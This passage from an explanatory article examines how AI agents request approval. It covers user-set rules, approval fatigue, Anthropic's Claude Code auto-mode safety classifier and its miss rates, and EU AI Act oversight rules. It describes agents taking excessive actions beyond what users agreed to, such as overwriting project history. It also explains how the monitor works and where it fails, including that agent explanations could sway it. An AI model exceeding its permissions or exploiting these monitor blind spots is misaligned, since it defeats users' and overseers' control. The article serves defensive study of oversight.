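| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions in this group ran because of an "allow" rule. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

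It's unclear why these people approved so much. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, or they took the prompt as proof that the system was working. The most cautious people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which raises the approval rate among the rest. But even if every action that a "never" rule blocked counts as a refusal, the group approved 58%. One weakness of the comparison is that Yan recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random. The difference from the group with the automated check was also not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

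Yan's results also count against a simple fatigue explanation. In the group with the automated check, seven of the ten prompts concerned actions that went too far, so people can't have learned during the session that prompts are nearly always harmless. They still approved almost half of those actions, perhaps because they found them helpful. For example, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little damage. An 11-minute session can't show how months of prompts would affect the same people.

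A "never" rule still works when the user is tired, but only if the software recognises which actions it covers. Yan's classifier, which sorts tools by their consequences, failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. The rules that Claude Code users write have a different fault, because someone who allows all Python programs usually just wants to stop clicking. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

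### Letting software handle routine actions

Showing fewer prompts should help if the ones removed are useless. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant drug alerts. For agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk ones run automatically, risky ones need approval and some never run.

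Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system that checks only some of an agent's actions. Reading and searching files needs no approval. Neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse the edits later. A model screens everything else, such as running commands or contacting outside services. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders those flags.

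The second pass cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

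The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which a human reviewer usually sees first, so that they can't sway the check toward a bad decision. Anthropic found that including both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions made the check worse at catching excessive actions.

Filtering also changes what is left for people to review. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates above, a person alone would block one or two of the ten. The check would block about nine, along with four harmless actions. If the software showed these 13 to the user, more than two-thirds would be dangerous, and reading them would be worth the time. Instead, Claude Code usually sends a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer way. It switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20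 in a session. The user never sees the dangerous action that the check allows.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study that supports filtering. The study compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, and found that the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

Reducing approval prompts often leaves users with less control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer whose decisions they could do little to inspect or adjust. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement.

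### Whether supervision wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond unread prompts. Users have to judge each action, follow the agent's plan and foresee side effects while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can review it. Because the agent does most of the work, users also get less practice and become less able to recognise when something is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, meaning that operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system does more by itself.

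Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could affect the agents themselves, since developers train models on human feedback. They blame design more than users. Developers measure speed and completed tasks, then tell people to "double-check" the results without giving them the means to do so. Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that slow people down at important points and help them regain an overview. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to notice fatigue and keep their skills in practice.

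Anthropic's figures support part of this case, since people do approve dangerous commands and did so more often late in a session. But even at the start of a session, testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands. If tired reviewers block 5% and software blocks 89%, an employer may prevent more harm by installing the software than by spending money on better-rested reviewers.

The long-term loss of skill is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from older forms of automation, interviews with developers and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. Nobody in these experiments supervised an agent for months. Automated checks would presumably make any such loss worse by removing routine decisions too, although people who approve requests without reading them already get little practice.

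The two sides agree on more than it seems. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who has let the software handle everything for six months would then have to judge the one command that matters, which is the situation Bainbridge described. The check also typically errs by misjudging what the user agreed to, which the user knows best. It would make sense to have software look for destructive commands and to ask people about aims and limits before the agent starts, preferably in a plan.

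### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The maker must design the system so that its overseers can interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly when people use the system's recommendations to make decisions. The article usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent's approval prompts.

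The Act, as adopted in 2024, was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027, so anyone who has to comply should check the current dates.

Awareness is a weak safeguard, since a third of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues knew they had become less careful and were still approving requests. Mitchell and colleagues note that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. A company could test this as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a harmful suggestion and counting how many people reject it.
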